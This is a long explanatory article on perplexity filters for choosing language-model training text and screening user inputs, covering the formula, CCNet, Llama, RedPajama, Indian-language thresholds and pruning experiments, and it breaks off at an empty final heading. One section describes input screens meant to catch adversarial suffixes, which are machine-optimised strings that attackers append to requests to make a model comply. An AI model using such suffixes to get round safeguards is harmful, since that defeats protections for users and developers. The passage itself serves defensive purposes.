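# Perplexity filters for language-model training data and user inputs

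## What is perplexity, and how does a filter use it?

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a particular language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of the text, given the pieces before it. The higher the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, the lower the text's perplexity. The name comes from Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM. Perplexity is normally used to compare models on the same text, where the model with the lower perplexity is the better predictor.

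A perplexity filter uses one fixed model to compare texts, and keeps, drops or flags each text according to its perplexity. Before training a language model, developers score web pages and leave some out of the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model first learns. After release, they use a filter called an input screen to score the messages and documents people send to the model and flag suspicious ones before it answers. The two kinds of filter have different purposes but use the same calculation, which causes many of the problems with both.

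### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into them. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes the most common method. It starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. This produces a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, in which most English words are whole and rarer words are split. Because the samples are mostly English, words in other languages are split more. In one of the chapter's examples, a 16-word Spanish sentence becomes 33 tokens, while its English translation becomes 18, with every word whole.

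The simplest way to get a next-token probability is to count. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a small collection of questions about restaurants in Berkeley as an example. The word "want" occurs 927 times in it and is followed by "to" 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or 0.66. An n-gram model uses such counts to predict each token from the few before it (a 5-gram model uses the previous four). KenLM is the usual software for building one. Large neural models use far more of the preceding text and can generalise from similar contexts, but they also output a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

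If an n-gram model's probabilities come from counts alone, a sequence that never occurred in the training text gets a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite. Builders of these models therefore shift a little probability from sequences that did occur to sequences that did not. This is called smoothing, and the method they choose partly determines how much a novel phrase raises a text's perplexity.

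### The formula and a worked example

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to one token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities together, taking the reciprocal, and then taking the Nth root gives the same number. The root corrects for length. Each additional token makes the product smaller, so without the root a long text would look improbable just because it is long.

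For example, a text could have four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, and a second version could have a much less probable third token.

| Token | Probability | Negative log | Probability, second version | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.50 | | 2.65 |
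| Perplexity | | 4.5 | | 14.1 |

A model would score a perplexity of 4.5 if it had to choose among four or five equally likely tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, any text in the language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If a model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of only 1.89, even though three words remain possible at every step.

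### What length does to the score

In the table, one token became 100 times less probable, which multiplied the perplexity by about 3.2, the fourth root of 100, because the text has four tokens. In a text of 40 tokens, the same drop multiplies perplexity by the fortieth root of 100, an increase of only 12%. In a text of 400 tokens, the increase is about 1%.

Short texts easily get extreme scores because a single surname, typing error or product code can raise the perplexity of a five-word message far above what a page of prose would reach. The model also has little or no context for predicting a text's first tokens, which make up a larger share of a short text. *Ask a Local* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements in model output, notes that the first few tokens of a question often have higher perplexity, and excludes up to five of them when calculating each model's normal range. Excluding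 five tokens from a six-word message would leave little to score.

In a long text, by contrast, a little gibberish barely raises the perplexity. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains 980 ordinary tokens, with a perplexity of 20 on their own, and 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole document scores about 22.6, an increase hardly anyone would notice. If the same gibberish followed only 20 ordinary tokens, the score would be about 447.

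A developer can partly get round this by cutting texts into equal stretches and scoring each one. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, similarly join all their training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so that no sequence scores high or low because of its length. But 20 unusual tokens still have little effect on the score of a 2,048-token sequence, and much shorter stretches bring back the erratic scores of short texts, so no length avoids both problems.

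### What a filter adds to the score

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes data filters as having a function that gives each text a number, a rule for deciding from that number which texts to keep and, if the rule needs one, a threshold.

A perplexity filter gets its scores from a reference model, a term Marion and colleagues use to distinguish it from the model that later trains on whatever the filter keeps. A reference model for training data has to run on little compute because there is so much text to score. Common Crawl, the web archive from which many corpora draw, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023. N-gram models are popular because they need little compute. The choice of text used to train the reference model matters at least as much, because the scores measure how improbable other text is by comparison with it.

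The rule has to specify which scores to keep, and these need not be the lowest. Marion and colleagues define three options by percentile. Keeping the lowest 30% of scores means dropping everything above the 30th percentile. Keeping the middle 30% means dropping everything below the 35th percentile or above the 65th, and keeping the highest 30% means dropping everything below the 70th. The low range holds the text most like the reference model's own training text, but also pages that are predictable because they repeat one phrase many times. The middle range excludes both the repetitive pages and the strangest ones. The case for keeping the high range is that a new model may have little to learn from text that is already easy to predict.

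The cutoff need not be sharp. Albalak and colleagues favour some randomness in quality filters, so that a page that misses the cutoff still has a chance of being included. They argue that no reference text contains examples of every kind of good text.

An input screen uses the same parts in another way.

| | Filter on a pretraining corpus | Input screen |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Web pages, or stretches of them | Messages, and documents that come with them |
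| Moment | Once, before training | Each time, before the model answers |
| Scores that count against a text | High, low or both | High |
| Threshold | Often a percentile of the whole collection | A fixed number, set in advance |
| Consequence | The page stays out of the corpus | A refusal, a warning or a closer check |
| Cost of one error | One page fewer among billions | A person with a harmless request gets no answer |

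Input screens mainly target adversarial suffixes, which are machine-optimised and often unreadable strings that attackers add to requests to make a model comply. User messages keep arriving, so a developer can't rank a complete set of them to decide which to reject. One way to set the threshold is to score a sample of harmless messages and choose a perplexity that few of them exceed. Those few are false positives, meaning harmless texts that the filter rejects or flags. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through.

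A single false positive in the training corpus has a negligible effect, but if the filter repeatedly removes one kind of writing by mistake, the new model is trained on less of it.

### The same text, different scores

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on the same 1.5 million held-out words from that newspaper. The model that ignored context gave a perplexity of 962, the one that looked at one preceding word gave 170, and the one that looked at two gave 109. Whether a score of 170 is high therefore depends on which model produced it.

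Perplexity also depends on the model's training text. Jurafsky and Martin also generated sentences from n-gram models trained on either Shakespeare or the *Wall Street Journal*. Both sets of sentences were recognisably English, but they shared almost no phrases. They conclude that such models are almost useless for predicting text that differs from their training text as much as Shakespeare differs from a financial newspaper. A filter built on either model would give the other's sentences high perplexity scores, regardless of how well they were written.

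Perplexity also depends, less obviously, on the tokenizer. Suppose a model gives a rare word a probability of 0.001. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 1,000. If the tokenizer splits it in two, and the model gives the first piece 0.002 and the second 0.5, the word's probability is still 0.001, but its perplexity is now about 32, because the formula averages over two tokens instead of one. Vocabulary size matters too. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. The perplexity of such a model equals its vocabulary size, so a model with 50,000 tokens has a quarter of the perplexity of one with 200,000, although neither has learned anything. Jurafsky and Martin accordingly allow comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies.

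Researchers often try to remove the tokenizer's effect by dividing by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer, but this only partly works. The resulting measure, bits per byte, equals tokens per byte times bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and Schaeffer and Koyejo show that these changes do not cancel out. On English web text, an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, for reasons unrelated to the model.

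The same model, tokenizer and text can give different perplexity scores depending on how the text is split. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a longer text must be divided into portions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, gives an example in its guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate portions and 16.44 with overlapping ones, which give each token more preceding text.

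A perplexity threshold is only reliable for the set-up in which it was chosen. A developer who copies a cut-off of 500 from another system, or who switches to a newer reference model and keeps the old number, gets a different filter, possibly a much stricter or looser one. Rescaling can help. *Ask a Local* puts several models' scores on a common scale before comparing them, using the question, which all the models see, as the yardstick. This removes differences in the general level of the scores, but it doesn't correct for a model having seen very little of a certain kind of writing.

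### Improbable does not mean bad

Perplexity does not measure truth, usefulness, good grammar or intent. A false sentence made of familiar phrases can score low, as can a request for help with a crime written in plain English. A correct chemical name can score high. Perplexity filters have some appeal because garbled text and broken web pages tend to score high, but a good deal of sound writing does too.

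Dialect and register are the two kinds of language variation that matter most here. A dialect belongs to a region or social group and has its own regular grammar and vocabulary. One example is African American English (AAE), which many African Americans use. Jurafsky and Martin mention its words "finna", an auxiliary verb that marks the immediate future and does not occur in other varieties, and "talmbout", where mainstream American English has "talking about". A register belongs to a situation, such as forum chat, song lyrics or legal prose, and most people write in several. A reference model trained on Wikipedia, like the one in *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), gives low probabilities to words from most dialects and informal registers only because its training data contains little text in them, not because the words are mistakes.

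Treating improbable text as bad therefore requires an extra assumption. Albalak and colleagues write that developers who use perplexity-based quality filtering assume that high-scoring paragraphs are of low quality. They also acknowledge that "high-quality" has no settled definition for training text. Their working definition is text that people wrote and probably edited, such as encyclopedia articles, books, patents and journal papers, all of which use a formal register.

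An input screen depends on a different assumption, that attacks are improbable text and ordinary messages are not. The quality of the text is irrelevant. The assumption could hold for some kinds of attack but not others, and it might hold only for users who write standard English.

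## How is perplexity used to choose pretraining text?

Many perplexity filters for training data follow the design of CCNet, which Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook AI to turn Common Crawl into a separate collection of text for each language. CCNet gives pages a perplexity score but deletes none of them because of it, whereas later developers used the score to decide which pages to delete.

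### CCNet step by step

Common Crawl releases a snapshot of around 3 billion web pages every month. Wenzek and colleagues worked mainly with the February 2019 snapshot, which holds 24 terabytes of text.

Their program first removes duplicate paragraphs. It lower-cases each paragraph, replaces every digit with a zero, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short code from what remains. Paragraphs with the same code count as duplicates. Duplicates make up 70% of the text, and many are menus, cookie warnings and contact details. Comparing the whole snapshot at once would take too much memory, so the program looks for duplicates within batches of about 3% of the snapshot.

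The program then identifies each page's language. A classifier scores the page for 176 languages, and the program adds it to the collection for the most probable language if that score is above 0.5. Otherwise the program discards it. Many pages in other languages carry English cookie warnings that mislead the classifier, so removing duplicates before this step recovered pages in less common languages that the classifier would have labelled English or failed to identify.

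The last step in Wenzek and colleagues' program is to sort pages by perplexity. For each of 48 languages, they trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram KenLM model on Wikipedia. The model uses Kneser-Ney smoothing, which estimates the probability of an unseen sequence partly from how many different words each word has followed. The program scores the paragraphs of each page and splits each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity: a head with the lowest scores, a middle, and a tail with the highest. It doesn't score or split pages in languages without a Wikipedia model.

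The whole process takes little compute. Calculating perplexity takes 13% of the computing time in the main processing stage, compared with 33% for splitting the text into tokens. Processing a full snapshot takes about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores.

### What is in the head and the tail

Wenzek and colleagues tested whether the split tracks quality by training word embeddings on each part. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Researchers usually test them with analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?"

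| Part of the corpus | English score | Polish score |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Middle | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Tail | 62.0 | 59.9 |

Scores fall steadily from head to tail in both languages, though much more in English. This is fair evidence that the tail holds more junk, but weaker evidence that its writing is worse, because analogies about capitals and countries favour text that resembles an encyclopedia.

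Wenzek and colleagues also trained BERT language models in four languages, some on pages from the head and others on Wikipedia, and tested whether each could tell if one sentence follows from another. The models trained on web pages averaged 75.9% and those trained on Wikipedia 72.6%, with the largest gain in Urdu, from 57.3% to 64.3%. The experiment does not isolate the filter's effect, because no model was trained on the middle, the tail or unfiltered pages. The Urdu web text was also about twenty times larger than the Urdu Wikipedia, so the gain there could come entirely from having more text.

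Wenzek and colleagues call perplexity a "relative good proxy for quality". Journalism and other well-written pages landed in the low-perplexity head, and pages stuffed with keywords got high scores. Some valid text, such as blog comments written the way people speak and specialist forums full of jargon, also landed in the high-perplexity tail because its vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's. They chose not to remove anything based on perplexity, since some of this text could be useful for particular applications.

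### From a label to a deletion rule

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) describe XLM-R, a model trained on web text in 100 languages. They trained a language model in each language and used it to filter documents, but they do not say which parts of the text they kept. They cite CCNet for the method, and five of them had also worked on CCNet.

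Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used the method for a much more widely used family of models. Two-thirds of the training mix for Meta's first Llama models came from five Common Crawl snapshots processed with CCNet. Touvron and colleagues write that an n-gram model filtered out low-quality content, but they give no cut-off. They also trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. A page therefore had to resemble both Wikipedia's wording and the sources Wikipedia cites.

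In *RedPajama*, an open reconstruction of Llama's training data, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the rule explicit by keeping the head and the middle and discarding the tail. After the further classifier step, Common Crawl supplied 878 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in this first version. For the second version, they kept all three parts and published 46 quality measures for the documents so that other developers could do their own filtering.

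The second version also shows how much the old rule could remove. Its tail contains 80.5 billion of 113.3 billion documents (71%) and 59% of the tokens, although CCNet's three parts were meant to be equal. A developer who discards the tail expecting to lose a third of the pages could lose more than twice that. Weber and colleagues do not explain the imbalance, but cut-offs that divide one snapshot into thirds may not do the same for 84 snapshots collected between 2014 and 2023. Documents in the tail are also shorter, averaging about 850 tokens against 1,500 in the other two parts, which is consistent with the tendency of short texts to get extreme scores.

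*BERTIN* (2022) describes a Spanish model whose developers used perplexity to decide how often to sample a page, rather than whether to delete it. They divided the scores into quartiles and drew more pages from the middle two, to reduce both repetitive text and poor text. Pages at either end were less likely to enter the corpus but could still be included.

More recent projects vary a good deal in how they use the score:

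- The developers of *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) discard every document above a KenLM threshold, which they do not state. They do this after a language filter and a quality classifier, to catch badly extracted or badly encoded pages that the earlier steps missed.
- The team behind *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai corpus, used perplexity to check another filter. They suspected that documents of 21 to 170 words were of low quality, found that their perplexity was nearly as high as that of the unfiltered sample, and took this as support. Short texts can score high for reasons unrelated to quality, so the check is weak.
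- For English, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filters on web addresses, length and symbols, followed by quality classifiers, applied to a pool of 252.6 billion documents.

### Why each language needs its own threshold

Wenzek and colleagues found that perplexity scores were tightly bunched in some languages and widely spread in others. They attributed this to the size of each language's Wikipedia, not the quality of the web pages. The English model had 534M of training text (apparently megabytes) and the Gujarati model had 12M. A model trained on so little text has not seen many ordinary Gujarati words and phrases, so it gives them low probabilities. Using one threshold for both languages would penalize Gujarati web pages for the small size of the Gujarati Wikipedia.

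Splitting each language's pages into thirds by perplexity avoids that problem, but it puts a third of the pages in the tail however good or bad they are. It also doesn't improve the ranking within a language. If a small reference model gives a sound page a higher perplexity than a garbled one, the sound page is still discarded first.

Developers can instead set the threshold using text that people have already approved. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes Sangraha, a corpus for 22 Indian languages that includes websites volunteers checked by hand. For each language, its developers trained a 5-gram model on 200,000 documents from the checked part and scored another 100,000. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of those scores and applied it to two large existing web collections, CulturaX and MADLAD-400, in 14 languages.

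This test is designed so that a fifth of the approved documents would fail it. In eight of the 14 languages, less than a fifth of the web documents failed, and in Telugu only 3.4% did. The score evidently separates checked text from unchecked text poorly in those languages, though perhaps partly because the web collections had already been cleaned. *IndicLLMSuite* and *Rethinking KenLM* (2024), a paper on improving such filters, both list CulturaX as a corpus that its developers had already filtered by perplexity.

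In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) reused the 80th-percentile rule to filter out failures from 540 billion tokens of text they had generated with language models in ten Indian languages. They inspected the results and found that the rule flagged good text in some languages, so they raised the thresholds by hand. The table compares their final thresholds with Sangraha's.

| Language | Sangraha threshold | Share removed | BhashaKritika threshold | Share flagged |
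|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 606.7 | 8.2% | 5,800 | 11.1% |
| Gujarati | 792.5 | 8.4% | 7,740 | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 378.8 | 10.8% | 640 | 3.9% |
| Malayalam | 61.4 | 41.3% | 84,400 | 0.5% |
| Marathi | 277.8 | 20.4% | 5,400 | 2.2% |
| Punjabi | 229.7 | 35.5% | 520 | 0.7% |
| Tamil | 262.3 | 13.5% | 35,100 | 15.1% |
| Telugu | 377 | 3.4% | 23,100 | 1.5% |

Malayalam's threshold is the lowest in Sangraha and the highest in BhashaKritika, where it is nearly 1,400 times higher, so neither threshold would be usable in the other project. Different training text and manual adjustment must explain some of this gap, but the tokenizer may explain more. The four highest thresholds in BhashaKritika belong to Malayalam, Tamil, Kannada and Telugu, which are related languages that build long words out of many parts. If a model treats each whole word as a token, many of these words will be missing from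 its training text, whereas Sangraha's tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces.

Even with higher thresholds, the filter still flagged more than 10% of the Tamil and Bengali text, and Manoj and colleagues found that English names and nouns were raising the perplexity scores. In Malayalam the filter flagged too little. It flagged only 0.5% of the text, while a separate quality classifier labelled 45.4% as low quality, mainly because of repetition and incoherence. The classifier also makes mistakes, but repetition lowers perplexity, so no upper threshold would catch it.

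A more direct way to choose a cut-off is to train models on the filtered text and compare them. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a corpus covering many languages, did this for simpler rules, such as limits on average word length and repeated words. It collected statistics for each language from Wikipedia, web pages and a third corpus, derived thresholds by several methods, and trained many models in nine test languages to see which method worked best. This takes far more computation than reading off a percentile, but it shows how a threshold affects the trained models.

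### Hand-picked thresholds for scanned text

Perplexity filtering has a clearer target when the fault is mechanical, as with scanning errors. Software that converts page images to text can turn a poor scan into strings of letters that belong to no language. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter et al., 2025) describes a corpus centred on French that includes many scanned documents. Gouvert and colleagues scored the documents with CCNet's Wikipedia models, examined what the scores picked out, and chose a perplexity threshold for each collection below which they saw few scanning errors.

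| Collection | Documents discarded above |
|---|---|
| American Stories (historical US newspapers) | 2,310 |
| French doctoral theses | 2,000 |
| Eurovoc (European Union documents) | 1,500 |
| HAL (French scientific papers) | 930 |

The theses and the HAL papers are both French academic writing, yet one threshold is more than double the other, so the right threshold evidently depends on more than language. Gouvert and colleagues took web pages from the second version of RedPajama and dropped any with a perplexity below 10 or above 1,000. That upper limit would have excluded theses scoring between 1,000 and 2,000, a range in which they had found few scanning problems.

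They report that perplexity scores work well in practice for finding bad scans, though they give no error rates. For the first version of the corpus, they kept passages from the French National Library's books and newspapers that a classifier identified as French and that had a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. For the second version, they switched to the scan-quality ratings that already came with the documents, which perplexity had been a substitute for, and kept documents rated at least 90 out of 100.

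### Resemblance and difficulty

Every reference model described so far was trained on text its developers considered high quality, mostly Wikipedia. Albalak and colleagues call this general approach distribution matching, in which the developer picks a target and selects data with similar properties. Perplexity under such a model measures how closely a document resembles the target, so the natural rule is to drop documents with high perplexity.

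A developer can instead train the reference model on a random sample of the corpus that needs filtering. A high perplexity then means that a text is difficult, because it is hard to predict even for a model trained on similar text.

A little mathematics shows how the two are related. For any kind of text, the average negative log-probability under a model is the sum of two quantities. One is the entropy of the text, which is the average that even a perfect model of that kind of text would get. The other is the extra cost of using a model fitted to something else, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because perplexity is an exponential, the sum becomes a product:

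perplexity = (perplexity under a perfect model of that kind of text) × (mismatch factor)

The mismatch factor is 1 if the reference model is perfect for that kind of text, and larger otherwise. Suppose forum posts would score 60 under a perfect model of forum posts, and contracts 20 under a perfect model of contracts. A model trained on Wikipedia might give both 180, which is 60 × 3 for the forum posts and 20 × 9 for the contracts. The contracts are inherently much more predictable but further from Wikipedia, and a filter that uses only this score would treat both the same. Separating the two factors takes at least one more score, which is why some filters compare scores from two models.

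Training the reference model on a sample of the corpus brings the mismatch factor closer to 1, but more so for common kinds of text than for rare ones. Dolma, a large open corpus that *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) uses to test filters, takes 74.5% of its text from Common Crawl and the rest from sources such as Reddit, scientific papers, books and computer code. A small model trained on a random sample of Dolma would learn mostly from web pages, so some of the perplexity it assigned to books would still come from having seen few of them, not from their difficulty.

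A difficulty score also doesn't determine which texts to drop, since hard text may be either rich or garbled. Marion and colleagues, and later Ankner and colleagues, ran pruning experiments to find which range of scores is worth keeping.

Some reference models fall between the two types. Manoj and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia, Sangraha and FineWeb2, as well as synthetic text like the text they wanted to filter. This should reduce false positives on fluent machine-written passages, but it should also lower the perplexity scores of any flaws that the training text and the new text share.

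## Does choosing text by perplexity produce better models?

Choosing text by perplexity can produce modestly better models. In controlled experiments comparing the same kind of model trained on filtered and unfiltered text, a well-chosen perplexity range has typically raised average benchmark scores by one or two points, while a badly chosen one has lowered them by as much as four. The best range differs from corpus to corpus. In the largest comparison of filters, a simple quality classifier did better than perplexity. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their largest model trained from scratch on perplexity-filtered text had 4.2 billion parameters. The results are weaker evidence about today's corpora, which developers often clean heavily before considering perplexity.

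### Which part of the range to keep

Marion and colleagues compared the low, middle and high perplexity ranges of web text. They took 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl's May 2022 snapshot, after rules had removed repetitive and toxic pages, and kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text from each range. They trained a new 124-million-parameter model on each selection, then measured its perplexity on held-out text from the same snapshot.

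Keeping text with mid-range perplexity worked best. Test perplexity was 0.97% lower with the middle 50% of the text than with all of it, and 0.80% lower with the middle 30%. Keeping the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results. Marion and colleagues also tried two scores that take more compute. EL2N measures how large a model's prediction errors are early in training, and the other measures how much of a passage a model can reproduce word for word. Neither produced a model with lower test perplexity than training on all the text.

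Every 124M model processed 33 billion tokens, so the filter did not shorten training. A model given half the text went through it nearly nine times, while the unfiltered model went through the whole corpus just over four times. The result shows that repeating selected text can be slightly better than training on more text fewer times.

The best scores also came from a reference model with 52 billion parameters. Training on the text it selected gave a test perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result with a 124M reference model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token and scoring takes two. Scoring this corpus with the 52B model would then take about 30 times as much computation as training the 124M model on the selected text. That computation is easier to justify if many later models use the same filtered corpus.

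Marion and colleagues repeated the test with 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that perplexity filtering improved test perplexity by up to 1.5%. Deleting text at random also worked well at this size, sometimes better than keeping everything, but perplexity filtering beat it at every percentage of text kept.

### A small reference model and two kinds of corpus

A filter is more practical if the reference model is much smaller than the model trained on the filtered text. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tested this with a 125-million-parameter reference model and final models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained the reference model on a random sample of each corpus, so its scores measured difficulty rather than resemblance to Wikipedia. By the same rule of thumb, training the reference model and scoring enough text for the 3B model adds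 only about 5% to the computation.

They used two corpora with very different contents. The Pile combines 22 sources, including code, scientific papers and legal text, and only 16% of it is general web pages. Dolma is 81% web pages from Common Crawl, by their count. They judged each model by its accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, and ran every experiment twice. The table gives the average scores of the 1B models in the experiments that kept half of each corpus.

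| Text kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

On the Pile, the best setting for Dolma did slightly worse than no filter. But each corpus's best range from the small trials also improved the 3B models, which is useful because small trials take little compute. The 3B score rose from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. The filtered 3B models also matched the unfiltered models' final scores in 1.45 times fewer steps on the Pile and 1.14 times fewer on Dolma.

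Which text was kept affected the results more than how much was kept. On the Pile, models trained on 25% of the text scored about the same as those trained on 50%, and those trained on 75% scored lower. On Dolma, keeping 50% gave the best results.

The gain on Dolma, however, shrank with a larger model or more training text. It was 1.51 points for the 1B model but only 0.59 for the 3B model, and it fell to 0.84 when Ankner and colleagues trained the 1B model on five times as much text. The gain on the Pile stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 points in all of these settings. Dolma is closer to what most developers train on, and long training runs were already becoming common, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what developers can expect.

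Filtering also leaves less text, which matters when text is scarce. Ankner and colleagues simulated scarcity by shrinking the corpora until training had to repeat them. Filtering still helped when the model trained on unfiltered text made two passes over it and the model trained on filtered text, which had half as much, made four. With more repetition, the benefit disappeared.

### Why the best range changes with the corpus

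Ankner and colleagues offer no theory for predicting the best perplexity range, but their data suggest an explanation. Code and scientific papers are more predictable than general web pages to a model trained on plenty of all three. The Pile contains a lot of code and scientific papers, which fill much of the low end of its perplexity range, so keeping only the high end removes them.

Keeping the high-perplexity half of the Pile changed its composition greatly. The shares of GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, each fell by at least two thirds, while the shares of two web sources nearly doubled. Since the filter deleted half of the corpus, it kept at most a sixth of the text from the first three sources and nearly all of the text from the two web sources. It therefore worked much like a rule for keeping web pages.

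Dolma is mostly web pages, and its perplexity scores form a single symmetrical hump, while the Pile's have several peaks. In a corpus of one main type, selecting medium-perplexity text is the safest choice because it leaves out both repetitive and garbled pages. Medium-perplexity text also worked best for Marion and colleagues, whose corpus came entirely from Common Crawl. The Pile's developers had selected its sources by hand, so there was probably less garbled text to avoid at high perplexity.

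If this explanation is right, the gain on the Pile is weaker evidence for choosing text by perplexity than it seems. The tasks mostly test general knowledge, common sense and the understanding of ordinary prose, and a model trained on more ordinary prose should do better on them. A developer might get the same gain by increasing the share of web pages, without scoring any text. Ankner and colleagues do not report a comparison with a Pile reweighted in this way.

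### What the filtered models did worse

The average scores don't show that all four of the main filtered models scored lower than their unfiltered counterparts on symbolic problem solving, a group of tasks that includes mathematics.

| Model | No filter | Best range by average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, Pile | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| 3B, Pile | 4.88 | 2.91 |
| 1B, Dolma | 3.58 | 3.44 |
| 3B, Dolma | 4.40 | 3.30 |

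None of these models did much better than guessing, so the scores are a crude measure. The drops for the 1B models are probably noise, since keeping 25% or 75% of the Pile instead of 50% gave scores slightly above the unfiltered model's. The drops for the 3B models, 40% on the Pile and 25% on Dolma, are harder to dismiss. Removing most of the code and scientific papers could easily explain the drop on the Pile. Dolma also lost some technical text, though the shift was smaller.

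Reading comprehension also fell in two of the four comparisons. None of the five task groups covers programming, the skill that losing most of GitHub would most obviously harm. Ankner and colleagues recommend that later work test models on tasks from the domains the filter cut most.

### Why test perplexity is a poor yardstick

Researchers often judge a filter by the held-out perplexity of a model trained on the filtered data, because this takes little compute and is less noisy than task scores. Ankner and colleagues found that this can be misleading. Their 1B models trained on filtered data had higher task scores than those trained on unfiltered data but worse test perplexity, at 8.51 versus 7.83 on the Pile and 14.33 versus 13.53 on Dolma.

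The reason is that the held-out text came from the unfiltered corpus. Suppose half of it is web prose and half is code. A model trained on both might have a perplexity of 20 on the prose and 4 on the code, which gives 8.9 overall. A model trained only on prose might improve to 18 on the prose but score 8 on the code, which gives a worse overall perplexity of 12. Training on text like the test set lowers test perplexity, whether or not that text is useful for anything else.

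Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found the same bias and relied on task scores to compare filters. Their filtered model had a higher loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on unfiltered held-out text, but on its own training text it had the lowest loss of the models they compared, because the filter had removed the hard passages. A researcher could therefore make the same filter look good or bad by choosing the test text.

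Marion and colleagues' filtered models beat the unfiltered one on unfiltered test text, which put them at a disadvantage, so the improvement is probably real and may be understated. Their ranking of the three ranges is less certain, because the middle of a corpus resembles the whole more than either end does, and test perplexity would favour a model trained on it for that reason alone. The best support for their conclusion is that Ankner and colleagues also found the middle best on Dolma, using task scores.

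Marion and colleagues' ranking of perplexity above the scores that need more compute has no such support. They also fine-tuned some of their models on six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In their results table, a model trained on data filtered by EL2N has the highest average on each task, although their discussion names other winners for some of them. Several of the differences are within the noise, but none of these results show an advantage for perplexity.

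### Clean and noisy corpora

Muennighoff and colleagues asked whether filtering is worthwhile when text is limited. They tested this on C4, a fairly clean web corpus, and OSCAR, a noisier one. They measured perplexity with a 5-gram KenLM model trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and kept the quarter of each corpus with the lowest perplexity. They then trained models on the filtered and unfiltered text for the same total number of tokens, repeating the filtered text when it ran out. The table gives average scores over 19 tasks, again rescaled so that 0 corresponds to random guessing.

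| Corpus and model size | No filter | Lowest quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4, 2.8B | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 |
| C4, 4.2B | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 |
| OSCAR, 2.8B | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 |
| OSCAR, 4.2B | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |

They conclude that developers short of text should reserve filtering for noisy corpora. Their results for perplexity filters support this only weakly. The filter helped at both model sizes on OSCAR and at only one on C4, but the largest gain in the table is on C4. That gain is uncertain because the unfiltered scores average five training runs, while the filtered scores come from one. About a quarter of the gain also comes from a single 56-question task on which the unfiltered models' scores varied widely. Their deduplication tests support the recommendation better, since removing duplicates raised scores on OSCAR and lowered them on C4.

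Low perplexity was the right choice here but the worst for Ankner and colleagues, largely because the reference models differed. Ankner and colleagues' model gave its lowest scores to the easiest text, while the Wikipedia model gave them to text that reads like an encyclopedia. Such text helps with many benchmark questions, but it was less helpful for PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, on which the filtered model scored lower in all four comparisons.

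Marion and colleagues' experiments complicate this explanation. They tried a reference model trained on Wikipedia, which gave slightly better results than one trained on Common Crawl, but text from the middle and high perplexity ranges still produced better models than text from the low range. However, they judged the models by test perplexity, which would be higher for a model trained mostly on encyclopedic text.

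### Perplexity against a quality classifier

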